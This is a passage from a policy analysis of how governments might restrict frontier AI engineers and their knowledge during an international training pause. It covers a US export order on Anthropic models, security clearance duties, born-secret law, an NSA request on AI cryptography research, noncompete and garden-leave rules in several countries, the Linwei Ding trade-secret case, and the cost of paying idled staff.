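The government had a stronger case for barring some of Anthropic's own staff than for barring customers. Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay both single out employees who work directly with model weights, because the weights are the technology itself and showing them to a foreign colleague looks much more like a release. The case would be clearest for a Chinese citizen with access to the weights, but section 744.22 would still be an odd basis for excluding a Canadian. A court could have struck down the ban on customers and upheld part of the ban on employees. The 2025 rule on model weights, which was never enforced, had instead exempted most permanent staff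 of American companies.

### The lawsuit and the missing rule

No court ruled on whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. Its development team included Canadians working from Canada, and its product depended on Anthropic's models. Legion claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm and asked the court to cancel the order. It argued, among other things, that the department had exceeded its powers under ECRA, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026) reports. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. Anthropic negotiated and never challenged the order in court.

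The department has not replaced the order with a general rule, as far as the public record shows. Kessler told the committee in July that he expected the government to develop more rules on the release of frontier models. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could use its temporary list for emerging technologies to publish a threshold that applies to every developer.

Kessler said the current framework is a voluntary scheme that President Trump ordered on 2 June, ten days before the letter. Under the scheme, developers can give federal agencies access to a new model for up to 30 days before its release. He warned that if companies do not take part, BIS has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The letter may therefore still influence companies even though its order has lapsed. HSF Kramer cites reports that the administration also asked OpenAI to limit the first release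 of GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved organizations.

### The effect on foreign staff

No public evidence shows how the order affected the work of Anthropic's foreign employees. *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that many of the company's staff were foreign nationals, but no published account describes a stopped project or a reassigned engineer. The order covered their use of Mythos 5 for 14 days and of Fable 5 for 18. Anthropic has said that it cut off all users, but has not specified whether American employees kept some internal access. If they did, their foreign colleagues may have had to hand over work; otherwise, the order disrupted everyone's work in much the same way.

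Rozenshtein warned at the time that the order could exclude some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem. The company still trained its new classifier before the end of the month, so any loss of researchers may have delayed the fix but did not prevent it.

Legion's Canadian developers are the best-documented case of foreign workers who lost access, and The Next Web reported that they could no longer do their jobs. But Legion's American staff lost the same models that evening, and both groups could still use Anthropic's older ones. The case therefore shows the harm done by a complete shutdown, but is little evidence of the harm done by excluding only foreigners.

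### Controlling a model and controlling a person

On the first day of a training pause, a participating government could use the same kind of letter. Lutnick did not need a vote in Congress, public notice or a judge's approval, and Anthropic complied within hours. But he could undo the order just as quickly, and other participating states would worry about relying on a restriction that one official could relax in a private letter after a fortnight of negotiation with the company.

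The speed also depended on the order controlling access to a model, which Anthropic provided as an online service and could withdraw. Anthropic had no comparable way to erase what its engineers remembered about training it.

Anthropic failed to sort people by nationality because it had to do so immediately for a product available to hundreds of millions of people. Many requests also don't come directly from a person. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that customers build the models into internal tools and autonomous agents, so foreign employees may be using a model without ever logging in to it. A few thousand engineers would be much easier to sort, since their employer has personnel files and sponsored many of their visas. Customers may also be easier to sort next time, because Anthropic changed its privacy policy during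 the shutdown to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality. HSF Kramer presumes the change was an effort to comply with the order.

Blocking access to existing models could still be useful during a pause. If AI systems come to do much of AI research, as Scher expects, an idled engineer could make much more progress with a strong model than without one. But an order based on nationality would still let every citizen and permanent resident use these models, however much they knew about frontier training.

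The June order did not restrict where Anthropic's foreign engineers could travel or whom they could work for. An engineer who had helped to build Fable 5 could have resigned on 13 June, flown to Beijing and joined a competitor without breaching the order. The engineer would have had no access to the model but would still have known how to train the next one.

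## What does a security clearance bind its holder to?

A security clearance, unlike the June order, creates duties that continue after the holder leaves the job. In the United States, a clearance is a government decision that someone may see classified information up to a set level, usually Secret or Top Secret. In return, the holder promises to keep that information secret for life and lets the government monitor their travel, finances and foreign friendships while they have access.

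### Getting a clearance

A federal agency or a company approved for classified contracts must sponsor each applicant for a clearance, and the job must require access to classified information. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about past homes, jobs, relatives, debts, drug use and foreign ties. Investigators, mostly from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), then check records and interview people who know the applicant. Adjudicators decide whether the person is trustworthy enough to hold a clearance, and close relatives abroad can count against the applicant.

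Contractors' employees now wait an average of 243 days for a first Top Secret clearance and 197 days for Secret, according to ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers. In Top Secret cases, the investigation takes 97 days and the decision another 126. DCSA's earlier figures often covered only the fastest 90 percent of cases, so they look better than the new averages. DCSA's backlog of pending investigations has also grown, from 98,000 in January to more than 152,000, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for the third quarter of fiscal 2026. Adding all 5,000 people in Scher and colleagues' estimate of frontier technical staff would lengthen that queue by only about 3 percent, so the number of people to clear is not the main obstacle.

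Executive Order 12968, which President Clinton signed in 1995, reserves security clearances for US citizens. An agency can give a non-citizen with special expertise "limited access" to a particular project, but only for compelling reasons, and only if investigators can check the last ten years of the person's life. The non-citizen may see only information that the United States would release to their home country. For contractors' staff, limited access also excludes Top Secret material, nuclear weapons data and information on communications security.

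Clearance rules and export law treat green card holders differently. The June order did not cover Andrej Karpathy because he had a green card, but a green card does not make anyone eligible for a clearance. Of the three hypothetical engineers from China, only the naturalized citizen could get one, and adjudicators would ask him about any family in China.

### Travel, friends and money

Security Executive Agent Directive 3, which took effect in June 2017, sets out the duties of a clearance holder. Before a private trip abroad, the holder must submit an itinerary and, in most cases, wait for approval. Agencies can waive prior approval under conditions they set. They can also refuse a trip if it poses an unacceptable risk and they cannot reasonably ensure the safety of the traveller or of classified information. A holder who makes an unplanned day trip to Canada or Mexico need only report it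 within five business days of returning.

Holders must also report any continuing relationship of affection or obligation with a foreign national, and any contact with one in which they exchange personal information. They need not report casual public contact. Someone with Top Secret access must report much more, including foreign bank accounts and property, direct involvement in a foreign business, marriage, voting in a foreign election, and a foreign roommate who stays longer than 30 days. All holders must also report worrying behaviour by cleared colleagues, such as unexplained wealth.

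These rules would be awkward at an AI laboratory, where many of an engineer's friends are likely to be foreign colleagues. But the government already applies them to more than a million cleared employees at 12,000 contractor facilities, according to DCSA's *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting*, which acknowledges that reporting all their trips has been a burden.

The directive's own penalties are administrative, and the most serious one it names is loss of eligibility for classified work. That strongly deters an engineer who builds missiles for a living, but it would do little to deter an idled engineer who has a well-paid offer abroad and no classified work to return to. If an agency refused such an engineer's trip, the directive would give it no power to stop the engineer from boarding the plane.

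### After the job ends

Before seeing any classified information, a new clearance holder signs Standard Form 312, a nondisclosure agreement. It covers classified information whether spoken or written, marked or unmarked, and binds the signer for life unless the government releases them in writing. The signer also agrees to hand over any money earned from an unauthorized disclosure. Separately, the Espionage Act makes some disclosures a crime.

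Leaving the job ends most of the other duties.

| Duty | While the person has access | After the person leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Keep classified information secret | Yes | Yes, for life |
| Get approval for private trips abroad | Yes, unless the agency waives it | No |
| Report foreign contacts and finances | Yes | No |
| Submit writing for review before publication | If the person signed an agreement requiring it, as CIA staff do | Yes, if the agreement says so |
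| Refuse work for foreign employers | Outside work can cost the person the clearance | No general ban, though Congress has restricted some former intelligence staff |

People can remain eligible for access to classified information after their access ends. The Performance Accountability Council notes that its count of eligible people includes some who have left. Remaining eligible mainly helps them return to classified work without starting the clearance process again. It does not keep them in the country, whereas China restricts foreign travel by people who have held state secrets even after they leave their posts. The US government's automated record checks may continue to produce alerts about people who have left, but ClearanceJobs reports that officials have trouble reaching them.

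The Supreme Court enforced the lasting part of these duties in *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA analyst, had signed an agreement to show the agency anything he wrote about it before publication. In 1977 he published a book on the fall of Saigon without showing it to the agency first. For the purposes of the case, the government did not claim that the book contained any classified information. Six of the nine justices still ruled against him, without hearing oral argument, and ordered him to give his profits from the book to the government.

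*Snepp* gives the government a strong legal position against people who have signed. It would probably let an agency that hired idled engineers enforce a similar promise against them. But the ruling rested on the trust between an intelligence agency and its employee, and an engineer at a private laboratory may have no such relationship with the government. The remedy would also be hard to use, because an American court could reach Snepp's royalties but could not reach a salary in a non-participating state.

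### Knowledge that is secret without a clearance

Most classified information is secret because an official decided it should be. Executive Order 13526, which sets the general rules, allows this only for information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls. An AI laboratory's unpublished training methods usually meet none of these conditions. An official therefore could not classify what OpenAI's engineers know just because it had become dangerous, unless the company did the work for the government or gave the government control over the information.

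The Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954, covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of the special nuclear material that fuels them, and on the use of that material to produce energy. Such data are "born secret", meaning they are restricted from the moment someone thinks of them until the government releases them. On its face, the law covers even a physicist who works out a bomb design at home and has never signed anything. The government has applied it to private work. In 2001 the Energy Department classified parts of SILEX, a laser method of enriching uranium that an Australian company had developed.

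The main court test was *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a clearance, had worked out the principle of the hydrogen bomb from unclassified documents and interviews with scientists. The government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing his article. Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction. He accepted that much of the information was already public, but found that the article also contained vital concepts that were not. He reasoned that wrongly ruling for the magazine could contribute to nuclear war, an irreversible harm.

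The magazine appealed. Before the appeals court ruled, a newspaper in Madison published a letter by another amateur researcher containing much the same information, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* printed the article that November. One trial judge's ruling upholding the born-secret rule stood for a few months, and no higher court has decided whether the government can apply the rule to someone who neither had a clearance nor stole anything. Supporters of a pause could use Warren's reasoning about irreversible harm, but his case involved a known weapon, while experts still disagree about how dangerous more capable AI would be.

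The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also gives the government power over private knowledge by letting defence agencies review patent applications and ask the Patent Office to keep inventions secret. While a secrecy order is in force, the inventor cannot get a patent and faces up to two years in prison for disclosing the invention. An order lasts a year, and the government can renew it repeatedly. The inventor can claim compensation. Roughly 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years, many on inventions the government funded.

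In 1978 the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, had such an order placed on a cipher device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee. The government withdrew the order within about two months after the university protested, so this dispute, too, left the constitutional question open. The Act has a simpler weakness for frontier AI, because it applies only once someone files a patent application, and a company that keeps its training methods as trade secrets never files one for them.

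### Clearances at AI companies

The idea of requiring security clearances for frontier AI staff predates the present dispute. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), a widely read essay, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that protecting AI secrets from hostile states would eventually require clearances, constant monitoring of staff and much less freedom to leave. He wanted to protect an American lead rather than enforce a pause, but anyone enforcing a pause would have to deal with the same people.

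Companies have made narrower requests, such as Anthropic's March 2025 recommendation that the White House speed up clearances so that industry staff could work more closely with intelligence agencies. Some AI staff already hold clearances for government work, but no company publishes how many. When OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to install a model at Los Alamos National Laboratory, it promised that researchers with clearances would advise on safety. In February 2026 it said cleared engineers and safety researchers would support its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. These clearances let employees see government secrets but do not make the company's own training methods classified.

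### The NSA's request on cryptography

In 2026, the government began to consider clearances for research that companies were doing for themselves. That summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work.

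According to a New York Times story of 3 December, the NSA responded by asking OpenAI and Anthropic to stop the work and leave anything further to a few researchers in close contact with the agency (relayed in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

Three days later, Reuters reported that the NSA was considering going further. Its story, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two unnamed sources. The possible rules would require clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, let the NSA see significant code-breaking results first, and limit what commercial users could do. The same sources said that Anthropic had been on hold since October, that Google's work had stopped in November, and that OpenAI had also paused. VandeHei is less sure that all the companies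 complied.

The companies' own account is more guarded. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly told the government. The weaknesses do not affect the newer standards designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. The statement does not confirm a pause or mention clearances, but it cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

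OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was more accommodating. He said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in code-breaking research, and called encryption a special case because the government's interest in it is so strong.

Others object to the whole approach. The security researcher Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math", since foreign companies would continue the research. One of the Reuters sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If both figures are right, the pause had lasted about two-thirds as long as the American lead, although the lead in code-breaking may differ from the general lead in AI. Castro (2026) argues in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, written for the Information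 Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, that having fewer people looking for flaws would leave Americans and their government more exposed.

Soghoian's argument would be weaker against a training pause that China had joined, because the strongest foreign competitor would have stopped too. Castro's objection is specific to cryptography, where finding a flaw is the first step to repairing it. Supporters of a pause do not think larger training runs make the world safer in the same way.

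The legal basis for the proposed limits is unclear. Democracy Now!'s *NSA Push to Nationalize AI Encryption Research Is Dangerous Threat to Speech* (2026) questions what authority the NSA has to impose them, and Reuters could not establish whether the proposals would become formal requirements or who would enforce them. Clearance rules usually apply to people who do sensitive work for the government, which has rarely used them to restrict theoretical science. If the small teams worked under a government contract, officials would have a much stronger claim to classify their results. That may be part of the appeal of small teams, though no report says so.

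The proposal would affect foreign staff most. One Reuters source said that officials might classify some non-American cryptographers' own work and then forbid them to read it. Companies would have to seek exemptions or reserve the research for Americans. If officials treated the findings as information on communications security, the existing limited access for contractors' non-citizen staff would not help.

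### Clearing engineers for a training pause

The average Top Secret case takes eight months, so a government that wanted to use clearances in a pause would need to start before the announcement. If the United States paused alone, the six-month lead that Scher and colleagues guess at could be gone before the first engineers were cleared. The couple of years they allow for a joint pause with China would be enough to clear most eligible people. Interim clearances, which the government can grant after initial checks, would help in the first months.

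A clearance also depends on having a job that requires access, and a pause takes that job away. The government could create new jobs by hiring idled engineers to inspect data centres or do permitted safety research. They would then have a salary and a reason to accept travel approval requirements, which may do more to keep them in the country than the secrecy agreement. But they could end the supervision by resigning, and no one could force them to apply.

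Non-citizens would mostly be left out, including permanent residents who had spent years at an American laboratory. Many of them could also find work in their home countries fairly easily. Limited access would help a citizen of a non-participating state little, because it covers only what the United States would be willing to release to that state, and the pause would be meant to prevent any release.

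The hardest problem is knowledge that people already have. Standard Form 312 covers classified information. If an engineer learned an unclassified training method at a private laboratory in 2025, signing the form in 2027 would not by itself make the method classified. The government could offer a broader contract that covers earlier know-how, and *Snepp* suggests that courts might enforce it, but only against people who signed it.

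Congress would need to pass a new law to bind everyone, probably one modelled on the Atomic Energy Act. The law could forbid anyone, whatever their citizenship, to disclose certain training methods, however they had learned them. Because it would ban only future disclosures, the constitutional rule against retroactive crimes would be a lesser obstacle than free speech, the question that *The Progressive* left open. Congress would also have to describe the forbidden knowledge. In 1946 most bomb designers had worked inside one secret government project, whereas AI researchers have published much of their field. A law that covered methods already published would achieve little and be hard to defend in court.

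Secrecy could even hinder the agreement. Scher and colleagues propose checking compliance with the research restrictions partly through interviews with researchers and reports from whistleblowers, and they want the United States and China to be able to verify each other's compliance independently. If American training methods were classified, an engineer who described past work to a Chinese inspector could be committing a crime. Washington would have to authorize those conversations and decide how much to reveal of the know-how it had spent years keeping from China.

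## How long can noncompete clauses and garden leave hold an engineer?

A security clearance restricts only people whom a government has given access to secrets, but an employer can put restrictions in the contract of almost anyone it hires. In Britain, China and much of the United States, these can keep an engineer from working for competitors for months or even years. California, where most of the leading American AI companies have their headquarters, does not enforce such restrictions.

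### Contracts and trade secrets

A noncompete clause takes effect when the job ends, and the former employer can ask a court to enforce it. During garden leave, a paid notice period away from work, the engineer is still an employee and therefore owes the employer loyalty, so the employer can object to any other job.

A confidentiality agreement lets the engineer work anywhere but forbids disclosing or using the employer's secrets, often for as long as they remain secret. Trade-secret law imposes a similar duty even without a contract. In the United States, trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because others do not know it, if the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

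Trade-secret law covers more of an engineer's know-how than the EAR, which may leave out knowledge of which ideas fail at scale. Nearly every American state has based its trade-secret law on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, and the Act's official comment expressly lists the results of long and expensive research proving that a process does not work.

Trade-secret law is much weaker at keeping an engineer out of a job. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a judge may not forbid someone to take a job. Any conditions the judge places on the job must be based on evidence of threatened misuse and "not merely on the information the person knows". Some courts applying state law have gone further. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court applied Illinois law to keep a manager from starting work at Quaker for about five months, on the theory that he would inevitably rely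 on PepsiCo's secrets there. California's courts reject that theory.

A noncompete clause spares the employer this problem of proof, since it need only show that the engineer has joined a competitor.

### The rules in four places

| Place | Can an employer enforce a noncompete? | Length | Pay during the restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No, with narrow exceptions such as the sale of a business | None | None |
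| Rest of the United States | Depends on the state | Often six months to two years, and up to four years for some high earners in Florida | Depends on the state, often none |
| United Kingdom | Only if the clause is reasonable | Typically six months, rarely more than 12 | None required |
| China | Yes, against senior managers, senior technical staff and others with confidentiality duties | Two years at most | Monthly compensation |

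California has refused to enforce noncompetes since 1872. Since January 2024, its law has also applied to clauses signed elsewhere, and workers can sue an employer that tries to enforce one. Californian AI companies therefore rely on confidentiality agreements, trade-secret law and shares that employees get only if they stay.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried to impose a similar ban nationwide in April 2024. A federal judge in Texas struck the rule down before it took effect, and in September 2025 the FTC voted 3 to 1 to drop its appeals. Ferguson and Holyoak (2025) objected in *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* that the rule would have ended thirty million existing contracts and overridden the laws of all fifty states. The commission now challenges individual employers, according to *Trump FTC Abandons Non-Compete Clause Rule, Prioritizes Enforcement Actions* by Gibson Dunn,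 whose lawyers led the case against the rule.

State laws differ widely. Minnesota, North Dakota and Oklahoma ban most noncompetes. Massachusetts allows them for up to a year, but the employer must pay half the worker's salary during that time or give something else that both sides have agreed on. Since July 2025, Florida has let employers hold workers who earn more than twice the local average wage to a noncompete or garden-leave agreement for up to four years.

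English courts presume that a noncompete is unenforceable. Ward Hadaway's *Restrictive covenants and reform* explains that the employer must show that the clause protects a legitimate business interest and is reasonable in scope, duration and geographical area. About 5 million employees in Great Britain have noncompetes, according to the Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025). Courts are likely to accept a noncompete longer than 12 months only in exceptional circumstances. Many workers obey clauses that a court would probably reject, partly because the losing side generally pays the winner's legal costs.

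The British government now wants to weaken these restrictions. On 9 October 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised legislation so that noncompetes would "no longer be a barrier to hiring" for promising start-ups (Ingham, 2026, *City warns Burnham against scrapping non-compete clauses entirely*). He gave no timetable. He also left the legal mechanism open (Crane, 2026, *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*), and the Budget added little detail (Law360, *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*). The CMA, Britain's competition regulator, has argued for reform on the grounds that job mobility is important for economic growth. The options in the working paper include a complete ban, a time limit, and a ban below a salary threshold, either alone or combined with a time limit. Under the combined option, an AI company could still restrict its best-paid engineers for a limited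 period. An earlier government promised a three-month limit in 2023 but never introduced it.

Even a complete ban on noncompetes might change little for senior staff. Ward-Brennan (2026), in *Banning non-competes is a hollow victory*, expects companies to replace them with longer garden leave. The Department for Business and Trade also raises this possibility, and notes that workers might benefit because they would be paid during the leave.

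Under China's Labour Contract Law, in force since 2008, an employer must pay monthly compensation throughout the restriction. If the contract sets no amount, the Supreme People's Court lets a worker who has complied claim 30 percent of their previous average wages, or the local minimum wage if that is higher. If the employer fails to pay for three months, the worker can ask a court to end the restriction. This is the most useful of the four systems for a pause, because it allows restrictions of up to two years and gives the engineer some income. But the restriction could end early if the company ran out of money or lost interest and stopped paying.

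### A year away from AI at Google DeepMind

London-based Google DeepMind is the best-known AI company to use these restrictions. In April 2025, Business Insider reported that some of its British staff could not join a competitor for a period after leaving. The restrictions commonly lasted six months, and a full year for some senior researchers, according to heise online's account of the report, *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*. Google described the terms as standard for the market.

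TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes a year of paid garden leave for some senior researchers, and quotes a former employee who called that "forever in AI". Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote publicly that DeepMind staff regularly asked him how to escape their notice periods and noncompetes. These accounts show that DeepMind was willing to pay a year's salary to keep some senior researchers out of the field, but not how many people it restricted or how often it went to court.

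Former DeepMind staff have since helped make this a political issue. Koopman (2026), in *End the non-competes! Tech bosses warn 'unfair' rules are choking UK growth*, reports that leading British technology founders called on the government that September to end the restrictions. Inherent Labs, an AI start-up founded by DeepMind alumni, published an open letter, signed by 20 founders, against noncompetes, long notice periods and garden leave. Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian article *Велика Британія планує скасувати правила неконкуренції, що розлютили ШІ стартапи*, also covers the letter and adds that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has promised to look at long notice periods too. If Parliament restricted both noncompetes and long notice periods, British laboratories would have few ways left to delay a departing engineer.

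Some of the duties that DeepMind's contracts impose on staff last much longer than a year. In November 2026, staff challenged a clause that forbids them to disparage the company for life, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026). They argued that it could silence warnings about AI risks, and Google said it would ease the terms for new hires. Such a clause does nothing to keep know-how in the country, and it could discourage whistleblowers, whom Scher and colleagues' draft agreement partly relies on to detect secret research.

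### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

An employer that cannot stop an engineer from moving to a competitor can still report theft. The most prominent AI case so far concerns Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Three years later, while an early-stage Chinese company was trying to recruit him, he began copying confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, as The Standard's *Ex Google engineers conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* reports. According to the indictment, he pasted the material into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. He also founded an AI company in China while still employed by Google.

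Ding resigned in December 2023, when he already had a one-way ticket to Beijing for early January. FBI agents searched his home the day before the flight. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury took three hours to convict him of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

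Judge Vince Chhabria threw out former Google engineer Ding's economic espionage convictions in August. Unlike ordinary trade-secret theft, economic espionage requires intending to benefit a foreign government or knowing that the theft will do so, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. Chhabria found no sign at the trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China were "affiliated with the government", according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026). He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

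Each theft conviction carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year minus a day, two years of supervised release, a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). Ding is appealing. In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026).

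The case is a poor guide to what would happen to an idled engineer who leaves with know-how alone. Prosecutors had the copied files, upload records and a suspect still in California. An engineer who took the same ideas in memory would have left no files or upload records. The process was also slow, with more than four years between the first copying and the sentence. That is far longer than the six-month lead that Scher and colleagues guess at for a pause by the United States alone.

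Prosecution may still deter people from copying files, which would help a pause a great deal. Model weights, source code and experiment logs would save a new employer much more time than one person's recollections. Ding's sentence was short, but the next defendant's could be longer, since Chhabria considered Ding's theft clumsy.

### Evidence from inventors and technology workers

Most of what economists know about noncompetes comes from changes in American state law. Michigan banned the clauses in 1905 and repealed the ban in 1985, apparently by accident, as part of a broader antitrust reform. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) used the repeal as a natural experiment in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment*. They tracked job changes through patents, which name the inventor and usually the employer. They compared inventors in Michigan, before and after 1985, with those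 in states that still did not enforce noncompetes, and adjusted for changes in the car industry.

Job changes in Michigan fell by about 8 percent relative to the other states. The effect was roughly twice as large for inventors with company-specific skills and for those who specialized in a narrow technical field. Frontier engineers are arguably in both groups. The lawmakers seem to have changed the rule by accident, so they were probably not responding to some other trend in inventors' careers. This makes the result more convincing than a simple comparison between states.

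In July 2015, Hawaii banned new noncompetes at technology companies. *Locked In?* (Balasubramanian, Chang and colleagues, 2022) estimated that the ban raised job mobility among technology workers by 11 percent and the wages of new hires by 4 percent. Using employment records from thirty states, the paper also found that technology workers stayed in their jobs longer where states enforced noncompetes more strictly. These workers also earned less, including in later jobs.

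These effects are too small for a pause to depend on. If 500 idled engineers wanted to join laboratories in non-participating states, a reduction of 16 percent would hold back 80 of them. That calculation probably understates a clause's effect on the person who signed it, because the studies measure a change in the law across all inventors or technology workers, including many with no clause. But it may also overstate the effect, because a Michigan inventor who decided against moving still had a laboratory to work in, whereas an idled engineer may have no reason to stay once the pay stops.

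A second Michigan study, *Regional disadvantage?* (2015) by Marx, Singh and Fleming, is more worrying for supporters of a pause. It found that after 1985 Michigan lost more inventors to states that did not enforce noncompetes, especially inventors who collaborated more and whose work had more influence. Balasubramanian and colleagues likewise found that technology workers were more likely to leave states with stricter enforcement.

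Some people respond to a noncompete by moving somewhere it can't be enforced. For an idled engineer, that could be a non-participating country. Moving from Detroit to San Jose is much easier than moving a family to another country and perhaps another language, so the Michigan result is better evidence that noncompetes push people to leave than of how many engineers would go abroad.

Noncompetes have a benefit that the mobility figures don't measure. The Department for Business and Trade cites a 2019 study in which moving from no enforcement to average enforcement was associated with 14 percent more training to upgrade or teach skills. Employers may also share secrets more freely with staff who cannot immediately take them to a competitor. Neither benefit would help a laboratory much if its training teams had gone home.

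### Does the clause survive the end of training?

English courts judge a noncompete by whether it was reasonable when the parties signed it, so a later pause in AI training would not automatically void it. The employer would still have to persuade a judge to grant an injunction, which is discretionary. Because the pause would close part of the business, the engineer could argue that the clause no longer had anything to protect.

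A company that still sold its existing models would have a fairly good argument for enforcing a noncompete. A foreign competitor that learned its methods could build a better product and take its customers, and the company would fall behind if the halt later ended. The argument would be much weaker if the halt were permanent and the company had closed its research division.

The employer's argument would also be strongest in cases that are not necessarily the most dangerous. A foreign company selling chatbots is clearly a competitor, but a foreign defence ministry that wanted a powerful model for its own use might not be, and some clauses would not cover it. The employer would lose no customers to the ministry, though other states might consider the ministry's project the greater threat. A private noncompete is poorly suited to preventing such a project, which is a matter of public interest.

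Whether a noncompete is enforceable also depends on how the engineer left. Massachusetts does not let employers enforce noncompetes against people they have laid off or dismissed without cause, so a company there that responded to a pause with mass layoffs would free those engineers from the clauses. In England, an employer that dismisses someone in breach of contract generally loses the right to enforce a noncompete. A government that wanted noncompetes to remain enforceable would have to persuade companies to keep idle staff on the payroll, or at least to dismiss them with proper notice.

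Paid garden leave could also allow an engineer on an H-1B visa to remain in the United States, because immigration officials normally count the 60-day grace period for foreign workers from the last day of pay. However, a long absence from actual work might raise questions about the visa.

### Enforcement abroad

Suppose an engineer leaves DeepMind in London and starts work in a non-participating state during the restricted year. An English judge could order the engineer to stop, punish disobedience as contempt of court, and order the seizure of assets in England. These measures would have little effect on an engineer who had no assets left in England and did not plan to return.

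The employer could ask a court in the new country to enforce a noncompete order from its home country. Courts are generally more willing to enforce foreign money judgments than foreign orders about where a person may work. They can also refuse to enforce an order that offends local public policy, and a state that had deliberately recruited the engineer would have a strong reason to view the order that way.

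Participating states might not help enforce a noncompete either. If the same engineer moved to San Francisco, California law would treat the London clause as void. That move would usually be harmless during a pause, since Californian laboratories would have stopped training too, but the engineer could still get round the restriction by going on to a third country after the Californian employer had won a ruling against the clause.

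An employer can more easily use money it still holds, because it doesn't need a foreign judge to cooperate. It can make unpaid bonuses or unvested shares conditional on not joining a competitor, which the Department for Business and Trade lists among the ways some employers might respond to a ban on noncompetes. At a company whose shares have risen sharply, an engineer may have millions of dollars to lose. But a pause could reduce the value of those shares, and a wealthy foreign employer could make up the loss.

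### An illustration of the cost of paid leave

The simplest way to make a long restriction acceptable is to pay engineers while they are kept from working. The table shows the salary cost for the 5,000 technical staff estimated by Scher and colleagues, using three round salaries chosen for illustration. The totals exclude shares, taxes and benefits, and would rise in proportion to the size of the group, which is probably larger now.

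| Assumed annual salary | Six months | One year | Two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $0.75 billion | $1.5 billion | $3 billion |
| $500,000 | $1.25 billion | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |
| $1 million | $2.5 billion | $5 billion | $10 billion |

These sums are large, but the industry could pay them. EconoTimes' figures for Anthropic, about 5,300 employees and more than $6.6 million in revenue per employee, imply revenue of roughly $35 billion a year. A year's leave for all 5,000 people at $1 million each would cost about a seventh of that, and several companies would share the cost. At China's default rate of 30 percent of salary, two years of compensation for the same 5,000 people would cost only $900 million if each had a salary of $300,000.

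Most of the money would go to people who would have stayed anyway. If one in ten of the 5,000 would otherwise join a foreign laboratory, a year's leave at $500,000 each would cost $5 million for every person it might hold back. Paying only the few hundred most important people would waste less, but they would be the most expensive to keep. Sam Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered some OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Even at $10 million each, 300 people would cost $3 billion a year, more than all 5,000 would cost at $500,000.

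Companies have little reason to pay for garden leave to support a treaty, so participating governments would probably have to require it or pay for it themselves. They might get more for the same money by hiring the engineers to do permitted work, such as safety research or inspections. Garden leave keeps skilled people from doing anything useful in their field, and de Freitas's account suggests that many of them hate it.

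### When the clause expires

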